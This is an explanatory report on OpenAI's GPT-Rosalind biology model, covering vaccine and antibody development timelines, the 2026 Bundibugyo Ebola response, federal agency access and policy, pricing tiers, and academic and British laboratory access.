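Human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen volunteers, Phase 2 looks at doses and immune responses in hundreds of people, and Phase 3 tests whether the product works, often in thousands. A regulator then reviews the evidence. The times below are rough figures for an ordinary vaccine.

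| Stage | Usual time | Where a reasoning model could save time | What would still set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and choice of candidate | 2–5 years | Reading research, running design software, ranking candidates | Laboratory tests of the designs |
| Cell and animal tests | 1–2 years | Planning experiments, analyzing results | Animals' immune responses, space in secure laboratories |
| Phase 1 | 1–2 years | Drafting the trial plan and safety reports | Recruiting and following volunteers |
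| Phase 2 | 2–3 years | Comparing doses, checking data | Recruiting and following more volunteers |
| Phase 3 | 2–4 years | Choosing sites, checking data | Waiting for enough people to fall ill |
| Regulatory review | About 1 year | Assembling and checking documents | The regulator's decision |

In an emergency, developers overlap these stages, and funders pay for doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

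Phase 3 is the hardest stage to shorten with software because the trial needs many participants, and a model can't replace them. Suppose 2% of unvaccinated people who have been in contact with a patient fall ill, and a vaccine prevents three quarters of those cases. In a trial with 2,000 vaccinated and 2,000 unvaccinated contacts, about 10 vaccinated and 40 unvaccinated people would fall ill, which is convincing. With 200 in each group, the numbers would be about 1 and 4, a difference that could easily be chance.

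A model might help more by picking better vaccine candidates than by picking them faster, though no one has shown that GPT-Rosalind can pick better ones. If a funder backs three vaccines that each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. Raising each vaccine's chance to 40% would raise that to about 78%.

University of Cambridge scientists used other AI tools to design a coronavirus vaccine that has already been tested in people. In June, Cara (2026) reported in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* that the vaccine appeared safe in a Phase 1 trial and produced immune responses to several coronaviruses. Phase 1 can't establish that the vaccine prevents disease, so it still has to go through the most expensive stages of testing.

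### Livermore's antibody work

Livermore had a working method for designing antibodies with computers well before OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind. *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron* (Desautels, Arrildt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the laboratory and its partners repaired an antibody whose potency against one early Omicron variant had fallen about 1,000-fold. The antibody was the parent of one of the two in Evusheld, a drug that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19.

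The researchers allowed up to nine changes among 25 positions in the antibody. That gave more than 10^17 possible sequences, far too many to test. Their software predicted how tightly each proposed antibody would bind three variants of the virus, whether it would stay stable when warm, and how closely it resembled natural human antibodies. Other programs used those predictions to select which sequences to simulate next.

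In less than three weeks, the system evaluated more than 125,000 candidates, or roughly one in 800 billion possibilities. The researchers narrowed these to 3,809 that offered the best trade-offs among the predicted properties, then picked 376 to test in the laboratory. Only about 5% to 8% of the designs bound Omicron better than the original antibody, depending on the variant and the batch. The best design differed from the original by four amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Mice that received it before infection with the resistant variant had over 50,000 times less viral genetic material in their lungs than mice given an irrelevant antibody.

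The small number of changes could matter as much as the three weeks of computing, because it might shorten the trials. Desautels and colleagues suggest that regulators might rely partly on the original antibody's record of safety and effectiveness. But the repaired antibody did not work against later variants such as BQ.1.1 and XBB.

Livermore then worked with the drug maker AstraZeneca on a newer antibody. *Preemptive optimization of a clinical antibody for broad neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Zhu, Rajan and colleagues, 2025) describes how they identified where future mutations in the virus might weaken the antibody and looked for changes to the antibody that would protect it against many possible variants at once.

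This project went from computer to laboratory twice, rather than once like the first. In the first round, the team tested 187 antibody designs and found 11 that improved binding to both of the mutations used for screening, though not by enough for a useful drug. The team then combined the best changes, designed 188 more antibodies and got 20 good leads. The best of these restored full potency against a variant that had escaped the original antibody, a 100-fold improvement.

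Zhu and colleagues also put the 11 most potent leads through the checks a manufacturer would want, including 14 days at 45°C. Seven deteriorated badly in the heat, and two of those clumped together completely. Faster computers would not shorten the heat test, but a model that could predict which antibodies were fragile could reduce the number of bad candidates a team has to test. The researchers who repaired the Evusheld antibody also listed clumping among the properties they wanted to predict in future.

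### What GPT-Rosalind is meant to add at Livermore

Shankar Sundaram, who leads Livermore's side of the collaboration with OpenAI, is a co-author of both antibody papers. Sundaram was the senior White House official for global health security and biodefense during the Biden administration, according to Livermore's staff page, *Shivshankar Sundaram*. In OpenAI's announcement, Sundaram says the AI tools are meant to connect design, simulation and experimental results "more efficiently", in addition to interpreting data and picking stronger candidates.

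That last aim suits GPT-Rosalind-5.5 best. Livermore already has physics simulations to estimate binding and a smaller language model that compares antibodies with human ones. Given its low protein-binding score, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would be a poor replacement for the simulations, but it could write the code that links these tools, read the laboratory results, and suggest which changes to combine in the next round. In the AstraZeneca project, people and specialized algorithms did that work between the two rounds.

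Livermore also has plenty of computing power for the simulations. In August 2024, the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration opened a supercomputer there dedicated to biological defense. The slow part may therefore be deciding what to simulate and working out why a design failed, and a reasoning model could help with both.

Dante Ricci, a Livermore scientist who worked on the Omicron antibody, hopes that researchers will one day find a safe, potent antibody within a week of detecting a pandemic pathogen, according to Livermore's *Innovating antibody design driven by artificial intelligence*. The computing alone took almost three weeks in the 2024 project, which started from an antibody that doctors had already used. A new pathogen might offer no such starting point. A manufacturer would still have to make any antibody found that quickly, and doctors would have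 to test it in people.

Livermore could measure what GPT-Rosalind adds by repeating an old design problem whose laboratory results it has not published. One team would use the existing tools, and another would use the same tools plus GPT-Rosalind. Livermore would then compare how many of each team's top 100 choices worked. Using unpublished results would keep the model from reproducing answers from its training data.

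### Enzymes at the Applied Physics Laboratory

The Johns Hopkins project involves enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Some enzymes can be used as drugs, for instance to break down a harmful substance in the body. Changing an enzyme's amino acids can make it work faster or last longer, but most changes have no effect or make it worse.

Researchers therefore have to screen many variants. An enzyme with 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one amino acid changed and about 16 million with two. A platform that predicts which ones are worth testing could save laboratories a lot of time and money.

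OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind is meant to speed up this screening for treatments, countermeasures and the characterization of emerging biological threats. Characterization means finding out how a new threat behaves, which defenders need to know before choosing a treatment.

OpenAI did not name an enzyme or a disease, or say how much faster the screening should become. The project is at the first stage of development, like most of Livermore's work. A good result would be a shorter list of enzymes that perform well in laboratory tests, and other teams would then need years to turn one into a drug.

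### CEPI's 100 Days Mission

CEPI's goal of a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a new threat is ambitious. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorized about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and even that was unusually fast. To meet the 100-day goal, developers would have to do most of the work before the outbreak.

CEPI studies families of related viruses, so that research on one member helps with the others. It invests in vaccine platforms, which are reusable delivery systems that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions they carry. It also keeps networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists ready to start work.

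CEPI's *Artificial intelligence* describes a proposed Pandemic Preparedness Engine that would act like "a kind of ChatGPT for vaccine developers". It would combine gene sequences, possible mutations, trial findings, regulatory knowledge and manufacturing data. GPT-Rosalind could already do some of this, but CEPI does not say there that it will build the Engine on OpenAI's model.

Buntz reported in May that CEPI "is applying" GPT-Rosalind to the mission, including against Ebola. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only access, which doesn't establish that anyone at CEPI had started using the model.

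### The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak

The outbreak involves Bundibugyo virus, one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people. Scientists identified it in 2007, and it had caused only two earlier outbreaks. The licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets a different species, formerly called Zaire ebolavirus, which caused the West African epidemic of 2014–2016.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on May 17, 2026, after the virus had spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. In early June, Congo had 282 confirmed cases, including 42 deaths, and around 1,100 suspected cases, according to Press Portal's *CEPI Says Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccines Could Be Trial-Ready in Months* (2026). The outbreak has since become the second-largest Ebola epidemic, after the one in West Africa. By November 30, Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly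 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

Two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo have reached human trials, both with CEPI funding. The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India developed ChAdOx1 BDBV, which uses a harmless chimpanzee virus to deliver instructions for making a Bundibugyo surface protein. Moderna's mRNA-1469 delivers similar instructions in tiny particles of fat. Both showed encouraging results in animals, and early trials in Britain and Canada suggested that they safely stimulate the immune system, according to *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* from Gavi, an international organization that funds vaccination in poorer countries. CEPI is also supporting two candidates that use another platform, rVSV.

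The main efficacy trial, Tumaini, vaccinated its first participant on October 26 in the Congolese city of Bunia, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It started with Ervebo because researchers don't yet know whether that vaccine offers any protection against Bundibugyo. The trial added ChAdOx1 BDBV on November 30, and Moderna's vaccine was due to follow shortly.

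| Event | Days after the emergency declaration |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announces CEPI's access to GPT-Rosalind | 12 |
| First volunteer receives a Bundibugyo vaccine in Phase 1 | about 68 |
| CEPI's 100-day mark, with no approved vaccine | 100 |
| Tumaini begins with Ervebo | 162 |
| Oxford's vaccine enters Tumaini | 197 |

The response missed the 100-day target by a wide margin but was much faster than the one in West Africa. Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* compares the two for CEPI. In 2026, the first Phase 1 dose came 80 days after the first reported case. In West Africa, this took more than twice as long, even though developers had already started work on a vaccine against the virus there.

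### Did GPT-Rosalind contribute?

CEPI has not credited GPT-Rosalind with any step in the vaccines' development. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) attributes the speed to earlier research on related viruses, adaptable vaccine platforms and networks the organization had set up in advance. CEPI activated six of those networks within three days of the declaration. Neither that publication nor CEPI's November announcement about Oxford's vaccine mentions an AI model.

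The timing also makes it unlikely that GPT-Rosalind contributed to the original designs. CEPI funded three vaccine developers within two weeks of the declaration, and OpenAI announced CEPI's access to the model on day 12. Scientists already had antigen designs (plans for the part of the virus that a vaccine shows to the immune system) and some early vaccine constructs from work on related viruses.

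CEPI's staff may still have used the model to read research or draft documents, uses that an organization might not bother to report. But neither OpenAI nor CEPI has given an example, so the outbreak provides no evidence that GPT-Rosalind sped up the arrival of a vaccine.

### What held the vaccines back

Vaccine design took little of the time before Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine entered its efficacy trial on day 197. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours. If Oxford's design had taken as long, a model that did it instantly would have let the trial start a day and a half sooner, on day 195 or 196.

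Manufacturing the first doses of the Oxford vaccine wasn't the main delay either. Once the Serum Institute had the materials, it took two weeks to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials. By the end of November it had made about 620,000 doses. Other candidates were less ready. In August, Hilleman Laboratories was still preparing to take on the manufacturing process for one of the rVSV vaccines.

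Trials took longer, with about 129 of the 197 days passing between the first Phase 1 dose and the Oxford vaccine's entry into Tumaini. In that time, researchers had to collect safety and immune data, WHO's advisers had to review it, and Congo's regulator had to approve the vaccine for the trial. In late August, the partners were still writing the trial plan, forming a consortium and preparing their ethical and regulatory submissions.

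GPT-Rosalind could have helped with some of that paperwork. If good drafts had saved two weeks, they would have helped far more than a faster design. But the organizations would still have had to agree on the plan, and volunteers' immune systems would have taken just as long to respond. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a more basic fix for American trials, in which regulators approve a general trial plan before an emergency and vaccines or drugs are added as they become available. Tumaini can also test several vaccines under one plan, but its partners had to set it up during the outbreak.

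Laboratory work also ran into practical problems. CEPI reported that researchers had tests, chemicals and blood samples from Ebola survivors, but that arranging transport and cross-border agreements delayed their use. Laboratories able to test vaccines in animals had limited space at first. CEPI also wrote that scientists still can't measure an immune response quickly. That problem is partly scientific, so a model might help researchers develop a better test, but shipping blood samples would still require signed agreements.

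Fieldwork was even harder. In June, CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, warned that insecurity in eastern Congo would complicate trials. Tumaini uses ring vaccination, which means offering a vaccine to contacts of a confirmed patient. Health workers first have to find the patient, identify the contacts, and reach them safely. At day 100, Lurie and Kelland judged that disease surveillance and contact tracing were far too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout, and a better vaccine design would not have fixed either problem.

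Money was short throughout. African health authorities and WHO sought $518 million for the wider response, and donors had paid out $333.2 million by late August. CEPI needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine program on schedule. Companies had little reason to develop a vaccine for Bundibugyo, a disease that had appeared only twice. CEPI argued in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* that the lack of a vaccine was "not down to poor scientific knowledge or limited technological innovation".

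OpenAI accepts much of this in its June action plan, where it writes that "Biology is physical" and asks governments to strengthen manufacturing and delivery. The company's tools could matter more where scientists have less to build on. Livermore's antibodies are a better case for computing than the Ebola vaccines, because finding a few useful changes among 10^17 possibilities is a computational problem.

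GPT-Rosalind could also help CEPI between outbreaks. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus for almost twenty years when the outbreak began, but there was no substantial data on a vaccine for it using the fastest platforms. If a model makes design and literature review cheaper, CEPI could prepare candidates for many more rare viruses in advance. Each candidate would still need animal tests, a Phase 1 trial and perhaps a small stock of doses. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the U.S. government to encourage such work by promising, before an emergency, to buy successful products. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, people had already started dying when Gavi made up to $40 million available for trial doses and eventual purchases.

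## White House briefings and access for federal agencies

Livermore had its own scientists, supercomputer and design method before it began working with OpenAI. OpenAI also wants the federal health agencies that would manage an outbreak in the United States to use GPT-Rosalind. The company has discussed biology with federal officials since 2025, but the evidence for those talks is much stronger than the evidence that any agency has the model.

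### The briefings

In July 2025, OpenAI held its promised biodefense summit at its San Francisco headquarters. More than 50 government experts came to discuss how OpenAI's systems could help with biological defense, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in August 2026. OpenAI also briefed the Trump administration.

When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026, it told Buntz that it had also briefed the White House and several agencies on its approach. It gave this information "on background", meaning that a reporter may use it but not name the person who gave it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches biodefense program*, a summary of an Axios exclusive, also attributed news of the White House briefing to OpenAI, so both reports rely on the company's own account.

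The August article also cited an anonymous person familiar with the meetings, who said OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies had recently taken part in a series of briefings on biological risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that the administration had "increasingly prioritized this important issue" and that the company welcomed its partnership. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

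There is little reason to doubt that the talks took place, but none of these reports named the agencies in the 2026 briefings or described what either side asked for. An official could have attended to hear how dangerous the newest models are, without any interest in using GPT-Rosalind.

### What an agency needs before it can start

Suppose a team at the CDC wants GPT-Rosalind to help interpret virus sequences from unexplained clusters of pneumonia. OpenAI would first have to approve the mission. In its June action plan, OpenAI favors projects "bounded enough to evaluate", so this one should have a better chance of approval than a general request to improve public health. The team would also need experts who can check the model's answers, and the CDC has them.

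The CDC would then decide who may use the account. That is easy with 20 permanent employees, but outbreak teams grow quickly and borrow staff. If a team needed access for 200 people within a week, slow approval could delay its work.

Data protection is harder. The sequences might come with patients' ages and locations. OpenAI promises in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) not to train its models on business data from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organizations. The CDC would want the same promise for GPT-Rosalind and would want to know who at OpenAI could read the agency's questions. OpenAI monitors use to catch misuse, but the questions alone could reveal that the government suspects an attack. One solution would be to have government reviewers with security clearances examine any flagged conversations.

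The team also needs somewhere secure to run the model. An agency's security officials must authorize an outside system before the agency can put sensitive data into it. OpenAI has a distribution deal for AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work, according to Buntz. This could make approval easier for agencies that already use GovCloud. However, the deal does not necessarily mean that GPT-Rosalind is available there, and classified work would need a more isolated system.

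Finally, the CDC has to buy the service or accept it free. On September 10, 2026, OpenAI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, announced an agreement that runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028. It eliminates the monthly license fee of $15 per user and halves usage charges. The CDC team would save $300 a month on licenses, and a $50,000 usage bill would fall to $25,000.

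OpenAI did not mention GPT-Rosalind in that announcement, so the discount may not apply to it. The company promised to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, a restricted service for cyber defenders, but it still has to approve an agency's mission before granting access to GPT-Rosalind.

### Which agencies have the model?

More than a million government employees already have ChatGPT through agreements with OpenAI. Buntz also listed a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department and deployments at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. Most of these arrangements have no known connection to GPT-Rosalind.

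| Federal institution | Known work with OpenAI | Access to GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | Medical countermeasures; ChatGPT for fusion research | Reported in May 2026 |
| CDC | Literature reviews with OpenAI tools | No public confirmation |
| Los Alamos | Biosecurity work and a deployment of OpenAI technology | No public confirmation |
| Sandia | Deployment of OpenAI technology | No public confirmation |
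| Defense Department | $200 million pilot | No public confirmation |

Among federal bodies, the evidence of access to GPT-Rosalind is strongest for Livermore. OpenAI presented the laboratory's work in the part of its announcement about government access, and Buntz reported that the laboratory was pairing GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers. But Livermore's Shankar Sundaram, quoted in the announcement, referred to "advanced AI tools" without naming the model. OpenAI was more explicit about the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, but neither is a federal agency.

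In May, OpenAI said it was moving to bring in agencies with a public-health focus. In August, the Post still described the company as "aiming" to provide officials with access. No federal health agency appears to have confirmed since then that it has access to GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI does not appear to have named one that does.

In September, OpenAI said the CDC was using its tools for literature reviews. According to OpenAI, these reviews had previously taken the agency days or months, and most initial reports now took less than 30 minutes. It also said that 92% of the participating experts reported productivity gains. OpenAI designed GPT-Rosalind partly to review research, but it did not say that the CDC had used that model. It also did not report the number of experts or an error rate, so the faster reviews may not be better.

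OpenAI publicized the CDC's literature reviews and a tax form in Georgia, so it would have good reason to ask permission to announce a health agency's successful use of GPT-Rosalind, its biodefense model. An agency could still be testing the model privately and may have good security reasons not to discuss it.

### Fewer biosecurity staff

As many as 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity by the end of President Biden's term, three former officials told the Post. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The few who covered it included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from the research organization RAND. The administration also closed the National Security Council's health security unit and broke up offices for biological threats at the Department of Homeland Security and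 in the intelligence community.

The former officials were anonymous, and some may want to defend work they contributed to, but NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* describes a similar decline. The White House pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and had been empty since mid-2025. In July 2026, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead it. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council. Former officials praised both but said two people were far too few.

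The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils handle pandemic preparedness together and work closely with the agencies. It told the Post that its commitment to addressing AI and biological risks "is clear and ongoing", and that it had been developing policy for more than a year. It did not answer the Post's questions about the staffing changes.

The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* partly defends moving pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, since new administrations often reorganize this work and the move puts it alongside the rest of biodefense. But the think tank also concluded that the cuts had left too few officials to deal with biological events. That seems fair, since reorganizing the work doesn't increase how much two people can do.

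The White House needs staff to decide which agency leads, keep six agencies from negotiating separate terms, and check what OpenAI tells it. It doesn't need 30 people to use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI describes the dangers of advanced AI in these briefings and also has a product to offer defenders. It may well be right about the dangers and the product, but officials should be able to reach their own view. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, already works with OpenAI and can give them some help.

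In his proposed 2027 budget, besides the preparedness cuts described earlier, President Trump asked Congress to cut the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) by 12.5% overall and to give the Energy Department $1.2 billion for AI, enough for seven supercomputers. If Congress agreed, the national laboratories would have more computing power, but the health agencies would have less money to act on the laboratories' findings. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025.

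Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reported that the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security wants more test sites, partnerships with industry and new internal roles to lead its biosurveillance work. At the Pentagon, a former leader of Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine program, is involved in using AI to develop defenses faster. Politico reported in August that the White House was launching an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. Any of these efforts could lead the government to use GPT-Rosalind, but none is evidence that it does so yet.

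### Who sets the terms?

OpenAI opened government access to GPT-Rosalind while federal policy on early access to AI models was unsettled. On May 21, 2026, President Trump postponed signing an executive order that would have created a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could shrink America's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

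Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had favored voluntary vetting, while David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a late push against the order. Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) complained that even an order with no mandatory authority couldn't survive "a few last-minute calls".

Eight days later, OpenAI announced its own arrangements for biology. Buntz observed that the company was "setting its own terms" just after Washington had declined to set common ones. The criticism was fair on May 29, but on June 2 Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

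Under that order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The rejected draft had allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that developers can also work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides which models are covered, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

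The order does little to settle who should get GPT-Rosalind because it is about cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House described it as a way for companies to share "cutting-edge cyber models" and added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The tests in the detailed framework, which officials finished in August, are cybersecurity assessments, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A model that is excellent at biology could therefore fall outside the framework if its hacking ability is mediocre.

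The order lets the government examine a model before wider release, mainly to learn what the model can do and prepare defenses. An agency that wants GPT-Rosalind instead needs permission to use an existing model in its daily work, perhaps for years. A 30-day examination would not determine who reads the agency's questions or what happens if OpenAI closes the agency's account.

The framework is also hard for outsiders to judge because the White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although an official said the administration was talking to many more companies. Smaller developers worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules and that "government-approved" closed models would gain an advantage, Fortune (2026) reported. Consulting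 the largest developers makes sense because the scheme is voluntary and would be useless if they refused to join, but it lets companies influence the government's terms as well as write their own.

OpenAI follows some federal rules in biology. On July 28, 2026, the administration released a policy that bars federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026). OpenAI ties its own ban on such research to the federal definition, so the new policy probably helps define what approved users may do. The government has settled more of its biological policy than it had in May, but it has no comparable public rules on access to a restricted biology model.

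Like all software companies, OpenAI sets terms for its customers, including federal ones, but it also judges whether an agency's public-health mission warrants access to GPT-Rosalind, a sensitive tool. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which governments decide which private organizations may handle dangerous biological materials.

OpenAI's power over agencies is limited because they can refuse its terms, use a general model or go to another developer. But if the CDC team had built its outbreak work around GPT-Rosalind, losing access during an emergency could be serious. The team would have to ask how a new virus spreads, and an automated monitor might flag those questions. OpenAI reserves the right to narrow or revoke access, and it has good reason to do so even for government accounts, since someone could steal a federal employee's login.

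A contract could deal with most of this. It could require OpenAI to suspend a suspicious user without closing the whole team's account, and to have someone available at any hour to restore access. It could also specify who may read the team's questions and set the price after the current government discounts end in 2028. The government would be more likely to get these terms if it negotiated for all its agencies at once, which again requires staff.

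Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that AI biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Similar triggers could apply to GPT-Rosalind access. For example, a declared health emergency could automatically allow an approved agency more users and require human review before OpenAI cut anyone off. If OpenAI and the agency agreed on these terms in advance, officials would not have to negotiate them during an outbreak.

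### The case for early access

OpenAI wants defenders to build their tools before less responsible people can use similar AI for harm. It expects these capabilities to keep spreading, whatever it does with GPT-Rosalind. In July 2026, it said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can get for free, lack the kind of protections built into its own models. If that is right, keeping GPT-Rosalind from the CDC would not stop someone from misusing one of those models and could leave the agency less prepared.

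The Post also cited a RAND report, which found that attackers have a significant advantage in biology because they can try repeatedly, while defenders have to deal with every threat. If defenses stop 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If defenses stop 99%, the chance is about 10%. A small improvement in defense can therefore matter a lot, although nobody has shown that GPT-Rosalind would provide one.

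The practical argument for early access is stronger. An agency needs time to approve a mission, choose users, protect data and authorize a system, and it can do this before anyone is ill. In the earlier example of a fast-spreading virus, spending two weeks on these steps during an outbreak would mean about eight times as many infections by the time the team started. Early use would also show officials where the model fails, at a time when a mistake would set them back only an afternoon.

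OpenAI's government route requires experts to review GPT-Rosalind's scientific work. The model could save experts time, but an agency with few of them can use only as much of its work as they can check. If the model writes a report in 30 minutes and an expert needs four hours to check it, the model could produce 80 reports in a 40-hour week, but one expert could check only ten. The agency could double the number of usable reports by hiring a second expert, but wouldn't get any more by using a faster model.

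The CDC could find out at little expense whether it needs GPT-Rosalind by using it to repeat 50 literature reviews the agency has already done with OpenAI's general tools. Experts would check both versions for errors without knowing which model wrote them, and record how long each review took to check. If GPT-Rosalind made no fewer errors and saved no time, the agency could keep using the general tools for this work and avoid the extra conditions.

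## Opening access to academic labs, paying customers and a British laboratory

No federal health agency has confirmed using GPT-Rosalind, but other organizations can get it far more easily than they could when Rosalind Biodefense began. Each step below expanded who may apply or changed what applicants get.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 16 | Qualified U.S. businesses can apply |
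| May 29 | Sponsored developers anywhere can apply; selected U.S. and allied government partners get a route |
| June 3 | Commercial access opens to eligible organizations worldwide |
| September 11 | The research preview ends |
| October 5 | Published prices take effect |
| October 15 | U.S. university labs can apply for free seats |
| October 24 | Britain announces a laboratory with access through Rosalind Biodefense |
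| October 30 | A limited set of organizations gets GPT-Rosalind-6 |

### From research preview to product

The June expansion came with version 5.5. OpenAI presented the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as part of the expansion. It also began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organizations without an Enterprise account. This helps smaller institutions, which may not want a large corporate contract just to use one model.

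GPT-Rosalind was in research preview, a label for an early product that the company may change, until September 11. OpenAI then announced that the model was "now available globally to eligible organizations", although eligible organizations worldwide had been able to apply since June. The more important change for customers was that they would soon have published prices to plan around.

OpenAI also promised in September that all eligible organizations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models as it released them. Not all customers are eligible for GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to "a limited set of approved Research organizations". Customers in the more basic Discovery tier stay on version 5.5 unless they pass another review.

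### What GPT-Rosalind costs

OpenAI charges API customers by the token, for both the input they send and the output the model produces. Cached input is material the customer has sent recently and sends again, such as a set of reference papers. The prices below are per million tokens and include OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, for comparison.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
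| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | $15 | $1.50 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |

The prices in the first row took effect on October 5. By late November, OpenAI was charging three times those prices for GPT-Rosalind-6, 50% more than it charged for GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose the wastewater nonprofit in Lima asks the model to explain an unusual virus, and the model processes 200,000 tokens of research and produces 20,000. The request would cost $1.50 with version 5.5, $4.50 with version 6 and $3 with GPT-6 Astra. If 150,000 of the input tokens were cached, the cost with version 5.5 would fall to about 83 cents.

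At 100 reports a week without caching, the nonprofit would pay $7,800 a year for version 5.5 or $23,400 for version 6. Either bill would be trivial for a drug company, but $23,400 could be a serious expense for a group of six. Sponsorship is therefore worth more to the nonprofit if OpenAI lets it use the newer model.

OpenAI charges U.S. agencies 10% more to use GPT-Rosalind-6 through its separate FedRAMP endpoints, which are connections for government customers whose cloud services must meet federal security rules. This suggests OpenAI is prepared to sell the model to agencies, though it doesn't show that any has bought it. Agencies can't get GPT-Rosalind through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, so OpenAI's distribution deal with Amazon doesn't help them much for now.

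### Free seats for American university labs

The Rosalind Academic Plan is for scientists who would struggle to pay. In *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, OpenAI offers eligible labs sponsored access to the model and tools for life-sciences research, with free seats (accounts for individual members). Unlike Rosalind Biodefense, the plan does not require a defensive project.

| | Paying customer | Academic Plan | Rosalind Biodefense |
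|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Eligible organizations worldwide | Labs at U.S. universities | Developers of defensive tools worldwide |
| Who pays | The customer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| API access | With separate approval | No | Yes |

The lack of API access matters most to labs that build software. A lab studying tick-borne bacteria could ask GPT-Rosalind why an experiment failed, but to have its own program send the model 5,000 genome reports overnight, it would need to pay for API access or persuade OpenAI to sponsor the work as biodefense.

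The head of the lab, or a designated lead, applies and then controls who has access. Sharing a university email domain with an approved lab does not give another lab access. Labs at universities that have an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI apply through that agreement instead.

Putting the lab head in charge has advantages, because a professor knows which student is working on which organism and would probably spot an odd request sooner than a company administrator could. But professors are busy, and few labs have anyone whose job is security. Students also come and go every year, and one who has left could still have an account months later.

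OpenAI warns that its enterprise privacy and security arrangements don't automatically apply to the Academic Plan. A lab with patients' genomes should check the plan's terms before connecting that data to the model.

The plan leaves out academic labs in other countries. A university lab in Peru can seek sponsorship for a defensive project, but it would have to pay to use GPT-Rosalind for ordinary biology. OpenAI's separate free program for researchers worldwide covers its general models, not GPT-Rosalind. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on November 16, OpenAI expanded that program, which is to give up to 200,000 researchers free ChatGPT. It planned to award the next 50,000 grants to eligible researchers first-come, first-served, and each recipient can include two collaborators.

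### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On October 24, the British government announced a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes up to £300 million of support:

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
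| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing power and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, trusted access to models and technical support |

OpenAI's access comes through Rosalind Biodefense. This is a much larger commitment than anything it announced in May.

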